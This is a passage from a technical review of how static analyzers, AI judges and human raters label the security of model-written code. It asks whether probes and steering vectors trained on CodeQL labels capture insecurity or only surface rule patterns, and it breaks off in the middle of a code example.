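Analyzers can also miss integer overflows. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) checked 250 programs from five models for these overflows using a solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a formula. A typical finding is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n numbers. If n is large enough, the multiplication wraps around to a small value, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. Checking n first prevents this. The solver found a value that triggers an overflow in 90 of the programs. Six analyzers together flagged two of those 90, and CodeQL flagged none. Both flags came from a Semgrep rule against the function `strcat`, which happened to appear in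 the same code.

One reason for caution about those numbers is that Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool that found the overflows. The solver also assumes n can take any value, so it proves that the multiplication can overflow but not that an attacker controls n. CodeQL's queries look for a path from untrusted input, which is closer to testing whether anyone could exploit the code. Part of the gap is therefore a disagreement about what counts as insecure. Blain and Noiseux did confirm six of seven selected flaws by running test programs, though they wrote those programs themselves.

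Analyzers can also fail to detect that a security check is inadequate. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a GPT-4o program that redirects users only to addresses that appear to belong to example.com. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass the check but leads to evil.com, because a browser treats the text before the @ as a username. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep raised an alert.

### AI judges: more flaws found, and a habit of saying yes

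On CASTLE, language models found many more flaws than analyzers did. OpenAI's o3-mini reported 126 with a precision of 63%, and DeepSeek R1 reported 148 with a precision of 47%. But o3-mini reported a flaw in 40 of the 100 safe programs, R1 in 59 and Llama-3.1-8B in 78. The prompt probably contributed, because it offered five points for each flaw found and deducted one for each false report. Under that scoring, reporting any flaw more than one-sixth likely to be real raises the expected score. When Dubniczky and colleagues joined several safe programs into one of over 400 lines, the models tended to report more false flaws, and most failed to reliably detect a single flaw hidden inside it.

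Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones are still biased towards one answer. Lbath and Amini ran two published multi-step detectors, VulTriage and VulAgent, on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and benign functions, using the same open models from 2026 for both. With Qwen3.8-27B, VulTriage flagged 75% of the benign functions, and its accuracy of 53.9% implies that it flagged about 83% of the vulnerable ones. With the same model, VulAgent flagged 32% of the benign functions and about 41% of the vulnerable ones, for an accuracy of 54.5%. Lbath and Amini counted a function as benign if the detector gave no verdict, which lowers both flagging rates. Changing the detector affected how often functions were flagged far more than how accurately the vulnerable and benign versions were told apart.

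Written yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. Wiryadi asked five open models about vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs. Both verdicts were right in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The verdicts evidently depend on what the two versions share, such as the function's name, its purpose and most of its calls.

A stronger judge helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Rahman and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with analyzers on 3,506 working programs, with every method set to flag 12% of the secure ones. Analyzers caught 18% of the insecure programs and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 21%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 27% when the researchers used its probability of answering "yes". Some of the study's security tests enforce limits that the task never mentions, and a judge that reads only the code has no information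 about those limits.

Blain and Noiseux report a much higher detection rate. They asked models to review 89 flawed programs that the models had written themselves, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Every program had a flaw according to the solver, so a judge that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 89 out of 89. Mistral Large scored 17 out of 17, but without safe programs in the test, it is impossible to tell whether it recognised the flaws.

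Irrelevant edits can also change an AI judge's verdict. In a 2024 study by Ullah and colleagues, which Wiryadi cites, trivial rewrites such as renaming a variable or adding an unrelated library call flipped the answers of GPT-4 and PaLM2 in 17% to 26% of cases. Both models are now several generations old, and the tests on newer models described here measure bias and accuracy, not how often such edits change a verdict. To guard against a related weakness, Rahman and colleagues removed all comments before the audit, because a comment such as "prevent path traversal" would let the auditing model rely on the developer's claim instead of the code.

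How well an AI judge agrees with experts depends partly on how well the experts agree with each other. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to label the same 50 programs from RiskyPy. The engineers agreed on 33 of them (66%), for a kappa of 0.36. The study's AI judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, for kappas of 0.46 and 0.47. It also agreed with the engineers on 85% of the 33 programs they had labelled the same way. With so few programs, these percentages could easily shift by ten points or more, but nothing here suggests that this judge is less reliable than a single engineer.

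Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, by contrast, reached a kappa of 0.94 on the 108 programs that two of them checked. Their task was easier, since they looked for one named flaw in each program, while Lunghi and colleagues' engineers had to decide whether the code had any exploitable flaw.

### Labels already in the datasets

Some widely used datasets contain these errors. Dubniczky and colleagues list how ten C and C++ datasets got their labels. Static analyzers labelled the 1.27 million functions in Draper, marking about 6% as vulnerable. The formal verification tool ESBMC labelled the 331,000 model-written programs in FormAI-v2. ESBMC cannot detect SQL injection or cross-site scripting, so a probe trained on FormAI-v2 would get no positive examples of those flaws. Several other datasets, including Big-Vul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes, take their labels from patches.

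Researchers who generate code for their own studies mostly rely on analyzers too. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers on code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025, and eight of them used analyzers to evaluate the code. Five of the nine included some manual inspection. Tony and colleagues (2025), for instance, reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones, which corrects false alarms but leaves any flaw the analyzers missed labelled "secure".

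Firouzi and Ghafari's review was an audit of this kind of data, since earlier researchers had generated the 1,080 programs and run both analyzers on them. CodeQL flagged about 214 programs, around 70 of them wrongly, and missed roughly 280 vulnerable ones. These results suggest that reviewing every flag perfectly would correct only about a fifth of CodeQL's wrong labels. Semgrep made about 210 false alarms and missed about 190 vulnerable programs, so the same review would correct about half of its wrong labels.

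### Which of these errors could a probe learn?

A probe can most easily learn false alarms that are triggered by a visible construct, such as the string `0.0.0.0` or a call to `pickle`, for the same reason as with `verify=False`. If the probe also agreed with a second analyzer, that would be weak evidence that it had learned more than the construct, at least where both tools have a rule for it.

A probe can learn an analyzer's misses when they cover a whole type of flaw. If an analyzer never flags unsalted passwords, a probe can fit its labels by giving all password-hashing code a low score, and the topic of a function is probably easy to read from the activations. The language model may still detect that something is missing. SPLASH, an auditing tool by Rahman and colleagues, has a model reproduce a finished program under two instructions, to review its security or its style, and looks for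 tokens that are much less likely under the security instruction. Where a check is missing, the model with the security instruction predicts the start of the check, so it gives the program's actual next token a low probability. In 77% of 808 pairs of insecure and secure reference programs, the line SPLASH ranked first was one that the secure version changes, compared with 27% for a random order. That test doesn't count fixes that only add lines, so it is weaker evidence about pure omissions. Even if hidden states carry such a signal, labels from an analyzer that misses these flaws would penalize a probe for using it.

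In the list example, a probe could approximate CodeQL's verdict by detecting that the code reads web input and builds a query from pieces of text. A probe that relied on this cruder pattern would repeat CodeQL's false alarm here and raise new ones elsewhere.

Errors that leave no trace in the code, such as a failed test for an unstated limit, would tend to average out. An AI judge's borderline verdicts would too, if they vary between runs. Lunghi and colleagues found that models served through an API sometimes gave different output for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. Differences in strictness are also fairly harmless, because they affect the cut-off between "secure" and "insecure" more than the ranking, and AUROC measures only the ranking. The two engineers seem to have differed in this way, using a similar scale but different cut-offs, since the same engineer was stricter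 in 15 of their 17 disagreements.

A probe can learn an AI judge's reaction to names only if that reaction is consistent. If the same change of name makes the judge more likely to flag one function and less likely to flag another, the resulting errors are closer to noise. The flip rates in Ullah and colleagues' study don't show whether the reaction is consistent, because they measure how often the verdict changed, not in which direction. To find out, a researcher would have to put the same names into many unrelated functions and record whether each verdict changed to secure or to insecure.

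## What did a probe trained on CodeQL labels pick up?

Yan and Yao's probes appear to be the only published vulnerability probes trained on a static analyzer's verdicts. There seem to be none in preprints up to October 2026 trained on the output of Semgrep, Bandit, an AI judge or the detector in CyberSecEval, a benchmark of insecure code. Yan and Yao wanted to find the parts of Llama that produce insecure code and change how those parts behave, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether a probe copies its labeller.

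### Pairs of answers to the same prompt

Yan and Yao took coding tasks from four existing collections and gave each task to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two prompts. The ordinary prompt described the task, and the other also asked for a particular vulnerability. Llama wrote ten answers to each prompt, and CodeQL labelled them all.

For the probes, Yan and Yao paired flagged and unflagged answers to the same ordinary prompt, which gave 4,260 pairs across five CWEs. Each prompt contributes equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, so the task alone does not predict the label, and guessing is right 50% of the time. They kept the other 5,082 pairs in CODESEC-PAIRS out of the training data because those pairs include a program that Llama wrote when asked for a flaw, and the probes could have learned to recognise signs of that request.

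The labels still have CodeQL's weaknesses. Yan and Yao present the following pair as a clear example of path traversal (CWE-022), a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Both programs unpack an archive:

```python
# labelled vulnerable
tar.extractall()

# labelled safe
for m in tar.getmembers():
    if not m.isreg():        # skip anything but regular files
        continue
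    tar.extract(m, '.')
```

The check blocks links and special files, which attackers can use to escape the folder, but nothing in the program checks file names. A regular file can have a name like `../../etc/passwd`, an attack that Sternfeld and colleagues describe for a similar program. Python versions before 3.14 don't reject such names by default, so on those versions the program is still open to path traversal even though it is labelled safe. A probe that detected this flaw would therefore lose accuracy.

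### What the probes could read

Each of Llama's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each CWE, Yan and Yao trained one linear probe on every layer and one on every head. The layer probes used the whole hidden state and the head probes used the 128 numbers that a head outputs, both averaged over the answer.

The layer probes reached an accuracy of 71% to 87%, depending on the CWE. The head probes varied much more across CWEs. None of the 1,024 heads reached 65% for path traversal, while 960 did for improper certificate validation (CWE-295). The counts for cross-site scripting (CWE-079), code injection (CWE-094) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) were in between.

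Even the layer accuracies look high for probes that detect insecurity, because a perfect detector of insecurity would disagree with CodeQL wherever CodeQL is wrong. If CodeQL were as unreliable as in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, a perfect detector would agree with it on about 57% of programs in a set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs. That estimate uses their overall accuracy figure. Their precision and recall, which don't quite fit that figure, give 67%. Yan and Yao's layer probes scored above 67% on every CWE. However, their labels are probably more accurate than this, because they chose CWEs for which CodeQL has validated queries. A perfect detector's agreement with those labels, which they did not measure, could therefore be well above 67%.

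Yan and Yao trained on 80% of the pairs and used the other 20% both to choose the best version of each probe, out of 200 passes through the data, and to report its accuracy. This may have raised the accuracies, especially on small datasets, where luck plays a larger part. Certificate validation had only about 157 validation programs, compared with about 538 for path traversal. But luck is unlikely to lift 960 uninformative heads from 50% to 65%.

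Yan and Yao also split the data by pair, and do not mention keeping all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split. Ten answers to the same prompt can be very similar, so a validation program may have a near-copy with the same label in the training data. Lbath and Amini checked for a related problem in their own probe by keeping every project entirely in training or entirely in evaluation, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. The effect on Yan and Yao's figures could be larger, because ten attempts at one task usually have more in common than functions from one project.

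### Why certificate validation is so easy to read

The rule-pattern hypothesis predicts the contrast between certificate validation and path traversal. CodeQL's rule for web requests depends on a single argument. If that rule produced most of the CWE-295 flags, nearly every flagged program contains `verify=False` or an equivalent, and its unflagged partner does not. Path traversal has no such marker. Both programs in a pair may open a file whose name comes from a visitor, and they may differ in a check that can be written in many ways. Yan and Yao describe code vulnerability as having "no shared surface tokens", which may be true of vulnerabilities in general but probably not of CWE-295.

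The number of successful heads also suggests that the signal is in surface features of the code. Only 64 heads fell short of 65% for certificate validation. The first three layers have 96 heads, so at least 32 heads in those layers reached 65%. Layers this early do little more than recognise words and short combinations of them. They could detect a function argument or characteristic vocabulary, but they are unlikely to represent what an attacker could do.

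The best layer for certificate validation was the last, while for the other four CWEs it was between layers 9 and 11. The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's hidden states, so their average over a program roughly summarises which tokens the model expected to write, which would include `verify`. This is also consistent with a probe that detects the argument, although a judgement of insecurity could persist to the last layer too.

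Sternfeld and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking when they probed the model before it had written any code. Flaws that depend on one local choice were harder to predict than flaws in handling input. The two studies use different models, labels and CWEs, so they are only loosely comparable. But we would expect this reversal if local flaws are easy to detect mainly because their pattern is already in the text.

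There is a rival explanation in which the probes detect neither the argument nor insecurity. Two answers to the same prompt can differ in many ways, and a probe can use any difference that goes along with CodeQL's label. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify how the programs in each pair differ, both by the size of the change and by what makes the safe version safe:

| How the two programs differ | Path traversal (022) | Certificate validation (295) | Cross-site scripting (079) | Code injection (094) | Unsafe deserialization (502) |
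|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,344 | 393 | 1,723 | 400 | 400 |
| Size: small edit | 8.2% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Size: moderate restructuring | 49.1% | 40.5% | 62.8% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Size: substantial rewrite | 42.7% | 50.3% | 29.8% | 26.1% | 21.5% |
| Fix: safer call swapped in | 12.4% | 11.3% | 31.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Fix: check added | 18.6% | 22.5% | 44.3% | 15.4% | 9.9% |
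| Fix: dangerous code deleted | 5.1% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Fix: unclear | 63.9% | 57.7% | 20.5% | 19.7% | 14.4% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different "unclear" shares, 55% for path traversal and 60% for certificate validation. On 200 pairs that one of the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4.1's labels agreed well with the human ones, with kappas of 0.73 for the type of fix and 0.81 for the size of the change.)

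The safe program in a pair rarely just omits `verify=False`. GPT-4.1 classified only 8.5% of the certificate pairs as deletions, and half the pairs are substantial rewrites. In the paper's example of a rewrite, which comes from path traversal, the vulnerable program appends product reviews to text files, while the safe one stores them in a database and validates a web form. A probe could distinguish these two programs by the database vocabulary alone.

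But rewriting alone does not explain why certificate validation is so easy to detect. Path traversal has a similar share of substantial rewrites and a larger share of unclear fixes, yet no head reached 65% on it. For the rival explanation to hold, the certificate rewrites would have to differ in a consistent way that the path traversal rewrites do not. Perhaps Llama tends to disable certificate checks in short scripts and leave them on in longer programs with error handling. A classifier given only the length and vocabulary of each program could test this.

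The remaining CWEs complicate the rule-pattern explanation. Yan and Yao report only that deserialization lies between the extremes, even though its pairs share a "near-uniform pickle-style pattern" that could have made the flaw almost as easy to read as certificate validation. One possible reason is that CodeQL flags a deserialization call only when untrusted data reaches it, so some unflagged programs may contain the call too.

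The certificate probes probably rely heavily on surface features, most likely including the argument itself. The path traversal result is harder to interpret. The layer probes still did clearly better than chance, which could reflect a complex rule pattern, a set of correlated differences or some representation of insecurity. The probe accuracies give no reason to prefer the last explanation over the other two.

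### Does Llama use what the probes read?

A probe can detect information that the model itself does not use. To find out which heads affect the choice between safe and vulnerable code, Yan and Yao switched heads off one at a time, a method called head knockout. It has three steps:

1. Give the model the prompt and the safe program, and record how likely it considers each token of that program. Average the logarithms of these probabilities, so that longer programs are not at a disadvantage. Do the same for the vulnerable program.
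2. Subtract the vulnerable program's average from the safe program's. The result is the model's preference for the safe program.
3. Set one head's output to zero throughout the answer, measure the preference again and record the change.

Suppose the preference for the safe program is 0.05 with every head working and 0.02 with one head switched off. The change is −0.03, so that head was promoting the safe program. A positive change would mean the head promotes the vulnerable one.

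For each CWE, Yan and Yao measured the effect of switching off each of the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. Probe accuracy had almost no relation to this effect, with Spearman correlations (correlations between two rankings) from −0.072 to +0.023. Depending on the CWE, the head with the largest effect ranked between about 64th and 250th by probe accuracy, so looking only at the top few dozen heads would have missed it.

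The correlation could be near zero even if accurate probes marked influential heads, because it uses signed effects. Heads that strongly promote safe code and heads that strongly promote vulnerable code sit at opposite ends of the effect ranking, but probes could be accurate on both. The probe ranking is also probably noisy. Hundreds of certificate heads passed 65%, so the order of the top 256 may depend on a few validation programs.

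Knockout doesn't separate a rule pattern from insecurity either. A head that makes the model more likely to write `verify=False` would have a large effect even if it had nothing to do with danger, because CodeQL's labels decide which program in each pair counts as safe. (Later studies of a model's own notion of insecurity need a different kind of intervention.)

### Steering the model towards unflagged code

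Yan and Yao next tried to make Llama write safer code by changing its activations during generation. They computed the average activation over the unflagged programs, subtracted the average over the flagged ones, and added a multiple of this difference at each token. In one version they changed the whole hidden state at the layer with the best probe. In two others they changed only some heads, chosen by probe accuracy in one and by knockout in the other.

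Their final method, DUOSTEER, adds a second vector, which points from incorrect programs to correct ones, at heads chosen by a separate knockout test. The aim is to stop the model from avoiding vulnerabilities by writing code that doesn't work. The table shows the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged for the relevant CWE, on 70 new tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the others:

| CWE | No steering | Best probe layer | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by knockout | DUOSTEER |
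|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (022) | 32.9 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Cross-site scripting (079) | 54.9 | 23.5 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Code injection (094) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Certificate validation (295) | 5.9 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization (502) | 64.7 | 39.2 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

Steering the heads chosen by knockout lowered the flag rate by about 21 points on average, compared with 9 points for the heads chosen by probe accuracy. DUOSTEER lowered it by 26 points and raised functional correctness by 7.5. These are best-case results, because Yan and Yao chose each method's settings using the test tasks. When they chose DUOSTEER's settings using separate data, it still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five CWEs.

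Certificate validation flaws were the easiest to detect from the heads, but steering the heads did not reduce them. Llama's rates of 5.9% and 7.8% are three and four programs out of 51, so there was little to reduce. In the repeat experiment on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, the rate started at 19.6% and DUOSTEER did not change it. Steering can fail for many reasons, so this doesn't show what the probes detect. But it does mean that a probe's accuracy can't be taken as a sign that the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads.

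A more direct test of the probes used their own weights as the steering vector. At the best probe layer, this lowered the flag rate by about 5 points on average, compared with 13 when the steering vector was the difference between averages, and it raised the rate for code injection and certificate validation. A linear probe's weights can reflect any small, consistent difference between the two classes, including a by-product of how the model writes each kind of program.

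Yan and Yao argue that steering captures something more abstract than particular tokens. Steering lowered the flag rate more in CWEs with a larger share of moderately restructured pairs, with a rank correlation of −0.90. They suggest that averaging over pairs that differ in many places cancels out the individual tokens and leaves a general signal of how to restructure the code. However, the correlation is based on five CWEs, and about 8% of random orderings of five items would give one at least this strong in either direction. Deserialization had the largest share of these pairs and the largest reduction, but it is also the flaw with the near-uniform `pickle` pattern, so a vector that simply discouraged `pickle` would do well there.

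In Yan and Yao's experiments, adding security hints to the prompt sometimes turned a program that CodeQL flagged into one it passed. In those cases, they measured how the hints changed the output of the most influential head for each CWE. The change was almost perpendicular to the steering vector, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.02. This is hard to explain whether the vector represents security in general or CodeQL's pattern, because successful security advice and the loss of that pattern should both have moved the activations along it. However, they tested only one head per CWE, and other heads may behave differently.

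### CodeQL supplied both the labels and the results

Yan and Yao used CodeQL's results to train the probes, compute the steering vectors and measure whether steering worked. Any flaw CodeQL cannot detect is therefore missing from all three. They acknowledge this by calling their measure a detectable-vulnerability rate, though CodeQL's false alarms also affect it.

If steering led Llama to replace `pickle.loads(data)` with `eval(data)`, where an attacker controls `data`, the new program would be at least as dangerous. But the flag rate for deserialization counts only CWE-502 flags, so the change would register as an improvement even if CodeQL flagged the `eval` call as code injection. The functional correctness check would also miss the problem, because its prompt tells GPT-4.1 to ignore security and lists `eval` and `pickle` among the things to disregard. Nothing suggests that Llama often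 made this substitution, but these measurements would not reveal it.

Yan and Yao did not use a second analyzer, AI judge, exploit or human reviewer to check CodeQL's security labels. The 500 hand labels, 467 of which matched GPT-4.1's, and the unit tests they ran for three of the CWEs measure only functional correctness. The labels on their 200 hand-labelled pairs describe how the programs differ, not whether CodeQL was right.

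The problem is common in research on secure code generation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) notes that earlier work relied mainly on CodeQL, and adds two more analyzers, Bearer and Bandit. For both the original Qwen2.5-Coder and three methods meant to make it safer, security scores were around 65% with Bearer and 75% with Bandit. This roughly ten-point difference is larger than some of the steering effects in the table above. In a manual check of 44 programs, the three analyzers each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them.

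Lunghi and colleagues had a model revise its code until Semgrep stopped raising alerts. The programs' Semgrep results improved far more than their security as rated by an AI judge. Steering a model with a vector derived from CodeQL's labels could produce a similar gap. If the vector removed CodeQL's flags but left the code exploitable, that would be good evidence that the probe had learned a rule pattern from the labels.

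A second measurement can take little work. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of whether a particular style of prompt improves model-written code, used nine checkers of its own and then ran Bandit on all 500 programs. The author chose Bandit because its developers did not know about the study and because Bandit's rules only partly overlap with the checkers'. The author also reviewed 18 of the checkers' findings by hand, and accepted a finding only if the code had the named defect in context, "not merely a pattern match".

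The same approach would suit Yan and Yao's steered programs, since there are only 274 for each method. Bandit would add little on `verify=False` or `pickle`, because it has rules for both, so the manual review would matter more. That review would also have to include programs that CodeQL passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones would miss any vulnerability that steering had hidden from CodeQL rather than removed.

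### Probes that use analyzers differently, or not at all

Lbath and Amini's detector resembles a probe trained on an analyzer's labels, but its labels come from developers' patches, and Semgrep's findings go into the prompt. The probe could in principle read those findings from the activations, but copying them would help little because Semgrep's accuracy on these functions is no better than chance. When Lbath and Amini removed everything from the prompt except the function, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. A probe with access to an analyzer's output therefore need not rely mainly on it, provided that copying the output doesn't help predict the labels.

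Lbath and Amini's probe was about 60% accurate, well below the 71% to 87% for Yan and Yao's layer probes. Lbath and Amini's test was harder however the code was labelled, because it used human-written C and C++ functions that differ mainly by a patch and are newer than the training code. That could explain the gap, but so could CodeQL's rules being easier for a probe to detect than real vulnerabilities.

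*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* is closer to Yan and Yao in method, since it also trains a separate probe for each CWE and then steers the model. Its labels come from an existing dataset of secure and vulnerable pairs covering nine CWEs, with only about 50 to 150 training examples for each. Using an existing dataset avoids training directly on an analyzer's output, but the labels may still depend on one, because a dataset's builders may have used an analyzer to decide which code changes counted as security fixes.

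In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) wrote their own secure and insecure versions of programs in Python, C/C++ and Java. They took the difference between the average activations for the two versions as the model's representation of security, and concluded that models are often aware of a vulnerability as they write it. An analyzer's mistakes can't directly enter these labels, but they note that handmade pairs may unintentionally differ in more than the intended concept. If the insecure versions contain `eval` and the secure ones avoid it, the difference could represent the call to `eval` rather than insecurity, as it could with CodeQL labels.

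## Do surface features of the code explain the probe's score?

A classifier with no access to the language model can sometimes predict an analyzer's labels as well as a probe can. When it does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents insecurity. This comparison takes little computing power, so it makes sense to run it first.

One such classifier counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The tokens `verify`, `=` and `False` form a 3-gram, and a classifier that gives it a large weight has learned the rule pattern for disabled certificate checks. Another uses only code metrics, such as the length of a function, the depth of its loops and the number of variables it declares. A third gets a 1 for each analyzer rule whose triggering construct appears in the code, and a 0 for each of the others.

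A researcher can test what the probe adds by training each baseline on the probe's training data, then training it again with the probe's score as an extra input. If the score doesn't improve predictions on held-out code, the probe adds nothing to the baseline for predicting these labels. The two may still rely on different features, because different features can carry the same information about the label. A probe that beats the baseline may only be detecting a longer or more flexible pattern than the baseline can express.

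For the simplest rules, the trigger baseline matches every label, so no probe can beat it. The baseline is more informative for taint-tracking rules, which flag only some of the programs that contain the construct. Suppose 200 programs call `eval` and CodeQL flags 120 of them. A probe that reads only the call would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these programs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 must also be reading something else, though that could be just the string `request.args`. A baseline with a few trigger indicators would also show how much of the accuracy of Yan and Yao's certificate probes can be explained by `verify=False` and its equivalents.

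### Word counts and code metrics on real vulnerabilities

Published work on code has used baselines to test detectors rather than probes. These detectors are language models retrained to classify functions, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Researchers in this field have long worried about shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compared an early neural detector, VulDeePecker, with a linear classifier on n-grams, examined which tokens drove VulDeePecker's predictions, and concluded that it relied on artifacts of its dataset.

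*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone, which discard the structure of the code. On the BigVul dataset, the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On Devign the scores were 0.62 and 0.68, and on DiverseVul they were 0.11 and 0.48.

F1 depends heavily on the share of functions labelled "vulnerable". In Devign the share is about 48%, so a classifier that labels every function "vulnerable" would score about 0.65, which is higher than the score from word counts. In DiverseVul the share is about 5%, and the same classifier would score 0.10. Word counts therefore largely explain the scores on BigVul but explain almost nothing on DiverseVul.

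High scores on BigVul are also suspicious because many of its labels appear to be wrong. Two security researchers checked 100 of its functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 39 were. If that sample is typical, a detector can reach an F1 of 0.96 only by also flagging most of the mislabelled functions. To confirm each of the 151 real vulnerabilities they found across the three datasets, the researchers also needed information from outside the function, which a detector that sees one function at a time does not have.

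Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared code metrics with language models on 224,533 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, of which 6,062 are vulnerable. Standard classifiers trained on 23 metrics, including the number of loops, type casts and `goto` statements, reached an F1 of 20.3%. UniXcoder, the best of five retrained language models, reached 20.7%, and random guessing 4.4%. The gap between the metrics and UniXcoder is well within the margin of error. A classifier given only the number of local variables in each function reached over 90% of the score obtained with all 23 metrics, presumably because long, complicated functions have more places for a flaw.

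Weissberg and colleagues then looked for signs that the language models rely on the same information. Linear regressions recovered most of the metrics from the models' internal representations. In UniXcoder, they explained 91% of the variation in the size of the function's syntax tree (R² = 0.91). Adding the 23 metrics to these representations changed F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average.

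In their last experiment, Weissberg and colleagues applied real edits to each function, taken from the commits before and after it in the project's history. Changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. They call this a causal dependency, but a commit that adds a bounds check also adds a branch, so the code's metrics and its security can change together. For the two largest models (about 7 billion parameters each), the figure was close to zero. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features, since they were no better at finding vulnerabilities than the smaller models. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

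All five models are small by current standards, so a probe on a newer model might well beat the metrics. Researchers would still have to test it against those metrics, or at least against code length.

### Subtracting a feature from the activations

A baseline shows what surface features can predict. Residualization asks whether a probe can still predict the label once a particular feature's linear effect is gone from the activations. For a feature f, such as the length of the code or a 0 or 1 for a call, it has three steps:

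1. On the training code, use least squares to fit h ≈ a + c·f, where h is the pooled hidden state. The lists a and c have one entry for each number in h.
2. Subtract the fitted part to get h′ = h − a − c·f. Use the same a and c for held-out code.
3. Train a new probe on h′.

If f is 0 or 1, this subtracts the average hidden state of code with the call from each hidden state in that group, and does the same for code without the call. Both groups then have an average of zero, so a linear probe trained to detect the call gains nothing from giving weight to any number in h′.

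The invented dataset of 1,000 snippets shows what happens to the rest of the signal. As before, suppose the hidden state has one number for the call and one for insecurity, each 0 or 1. The number for the call becomes 0 everywhere, and the number for insecurity changes as follows:

| Snippets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Call, insecure (200) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Call, secure (100) | 0 | −0.67 |
| No call, insecure (100) | 1 | 0.86 |
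| No call, secure (600) | 0 | −0.14 |

Every insecure snippet is now above zero and every secure one below it, so a probe trained on the true labels would still separate them perfectly. But a linear probe trained on the analyzer's labels would learn nothing, because those labels depend only on the call. Its failure would not show whether the model represents insecurity. Residualizing on a rule's trigger is therefore useful only if the labels vary among programs with the same trigger, or if the researcher has human-verified labels.

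A probe that still works after residualization may not have learned insecurity. The method removes only the features on the researcher's list. If programs that call `eval` on a visitor's text also tend to contain the word `request`, subtracting the effect of `eval` leaves most of the information about `request` in place. The method also removes only linear effects. Afterwards, hidden states for code that calls `eval` might have the same average as the others but be more spread out, which a more complex probe could detect. Similarly, if the effect of code length on the hidden states follows a curve, subtracting a straight line leaves part of it.

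### Why random labels don't expose a rule

Control tasks are a common check on probes, but they test for a different problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know whether a probe reads a property from the activations or is flexible enough to learn almost any task. They trained probes to label words with their part of speech, then trained the same kind of probe on a control task that gave each distinct word a random label. Because a word kept its label wherever it appeared, the probe could do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

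A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the second could have memorised much of it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property. For a vulnerability probe, however, the target property is whatever the labels record. The code patterns that trigger an analyzer's rule are real regularities, and the activations probably encode them very well.

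In the invented dataset, suppose the control labels are random but keep the 30% share of flags. The best any probe can do on new code is then 70%, by always answering "secure". On the analyzer's labels, the probe for the call scores 100% and the probe for insecurity scores 80%, so their selectivities are 30 and 10 points. Selectivity is therefore higher for the probe that copies the rule.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. Activations encode which word is present, which is all the control task requires.

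A control that targets the suspected shortcut is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

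For code, a researcher could shuffle the analyzer's labels among programs that contain the same trigger. With a taint-tracking rule, the probe's advantage over this control would show how much information it uses beyond the trigger. If the rule instead flags every `eval`, all programs with the trigger have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. The advantage would then be zero, correctly showing that the labels contain no information beyond the presence of `eval`.

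### Changing one thing in the code at a time

Edits to the code can separate the two hypotheses even when the labels cannot. Take an illustrative rule that flags every call to `eval` and nothing else. The original program runs a visitor's text as Python, and each edit changes one aspect of it:

```python
# Original: flagged and insecure
def total(request):
    expr = request.args.get('expr', '')
    return str(eval(expr))

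# Edit 1: keeps the call, but the visitor can only choose a fixed formula
def total(request):
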